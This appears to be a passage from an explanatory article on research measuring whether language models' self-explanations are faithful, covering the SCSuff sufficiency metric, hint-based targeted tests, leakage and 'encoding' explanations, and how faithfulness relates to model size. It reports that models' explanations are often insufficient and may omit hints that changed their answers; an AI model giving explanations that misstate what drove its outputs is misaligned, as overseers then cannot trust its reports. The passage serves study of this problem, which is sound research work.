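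SCSuff doesn't require a separate observer to predict anything, so its results can't depend on an observer's knowledge or ability. It also doesn't need a list of suspected shortcuts, whereas a targeted test can find only shortcuts that researchers have thought of. Such a test might add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, then check whether the output changes and whether the explanation mentions the hint. Nguyen and colleagues found that SCSuff's results matched those of targeted tests where they could run them.

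The researchers found that language models' explanations are generally insufficient. The slides describe the setting as favourable to the explanations, because the model chooses the alternative inputs itself. The researchers could also predict the highest and lowest SCSuff scores from the model's internal state at the final token. They suggest that SCSuff could help detect sufficient explanations and improve others.

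An insufficient explanation can still be true. The amount and the location may both have influenced the fraud decision, even if they didn't determine it. The finding also doesn't contradict the positive results of Mayne and colleagues on changed inputs, because an explanation can correct about a third of an observer's errors and still leave many outputs undetermined.

A high SCSuff score doesn't prove faithfulness either. If the "not" classifier were a language model that always used "not" when it wrote contradictions, it would give every alternative pair the same output, and its false explanation would pass. Leakage could cause a similar problem. Given the explanation "the answer is garage", a model could write other questions whose answer is "garage", then answer "garage" each time. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*,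 studied a related problem in feature attributions. They call an explanation "encoding" if it predicts the output better than the values it contains should allow. Testing the model on inputs written by people or by another model would help check a high score.

The results also differ on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. Nguyen and colleagues reported that SCSuff is only weakly correlated with model size and accuracy. In an earlier abstract of the work, *Sufficiency is Relative*, they described it as uncorrelated with both. Mayne and colleagues found that weak models gave less faithful explanations, but that faithfulness was no longer related to size above a modest level of capability. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), each doubling in size was associated with a 12-point increase in faithfulness.

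That last study instead has the model edit an input to change its own prediction, and counts the explanation as faithful if the prediction does change. A larger model may do better because it can better predict its own behavior. But it may also just be better at the task, since an edit that changes the correct answer will usually change an accurate model's prediction too. A researcher could test whether edits written by another model of the same size change the prediction just as often. If they do, the improvement with size probably comes from greater skill at the task. Sun notes that measures of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it, so their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.
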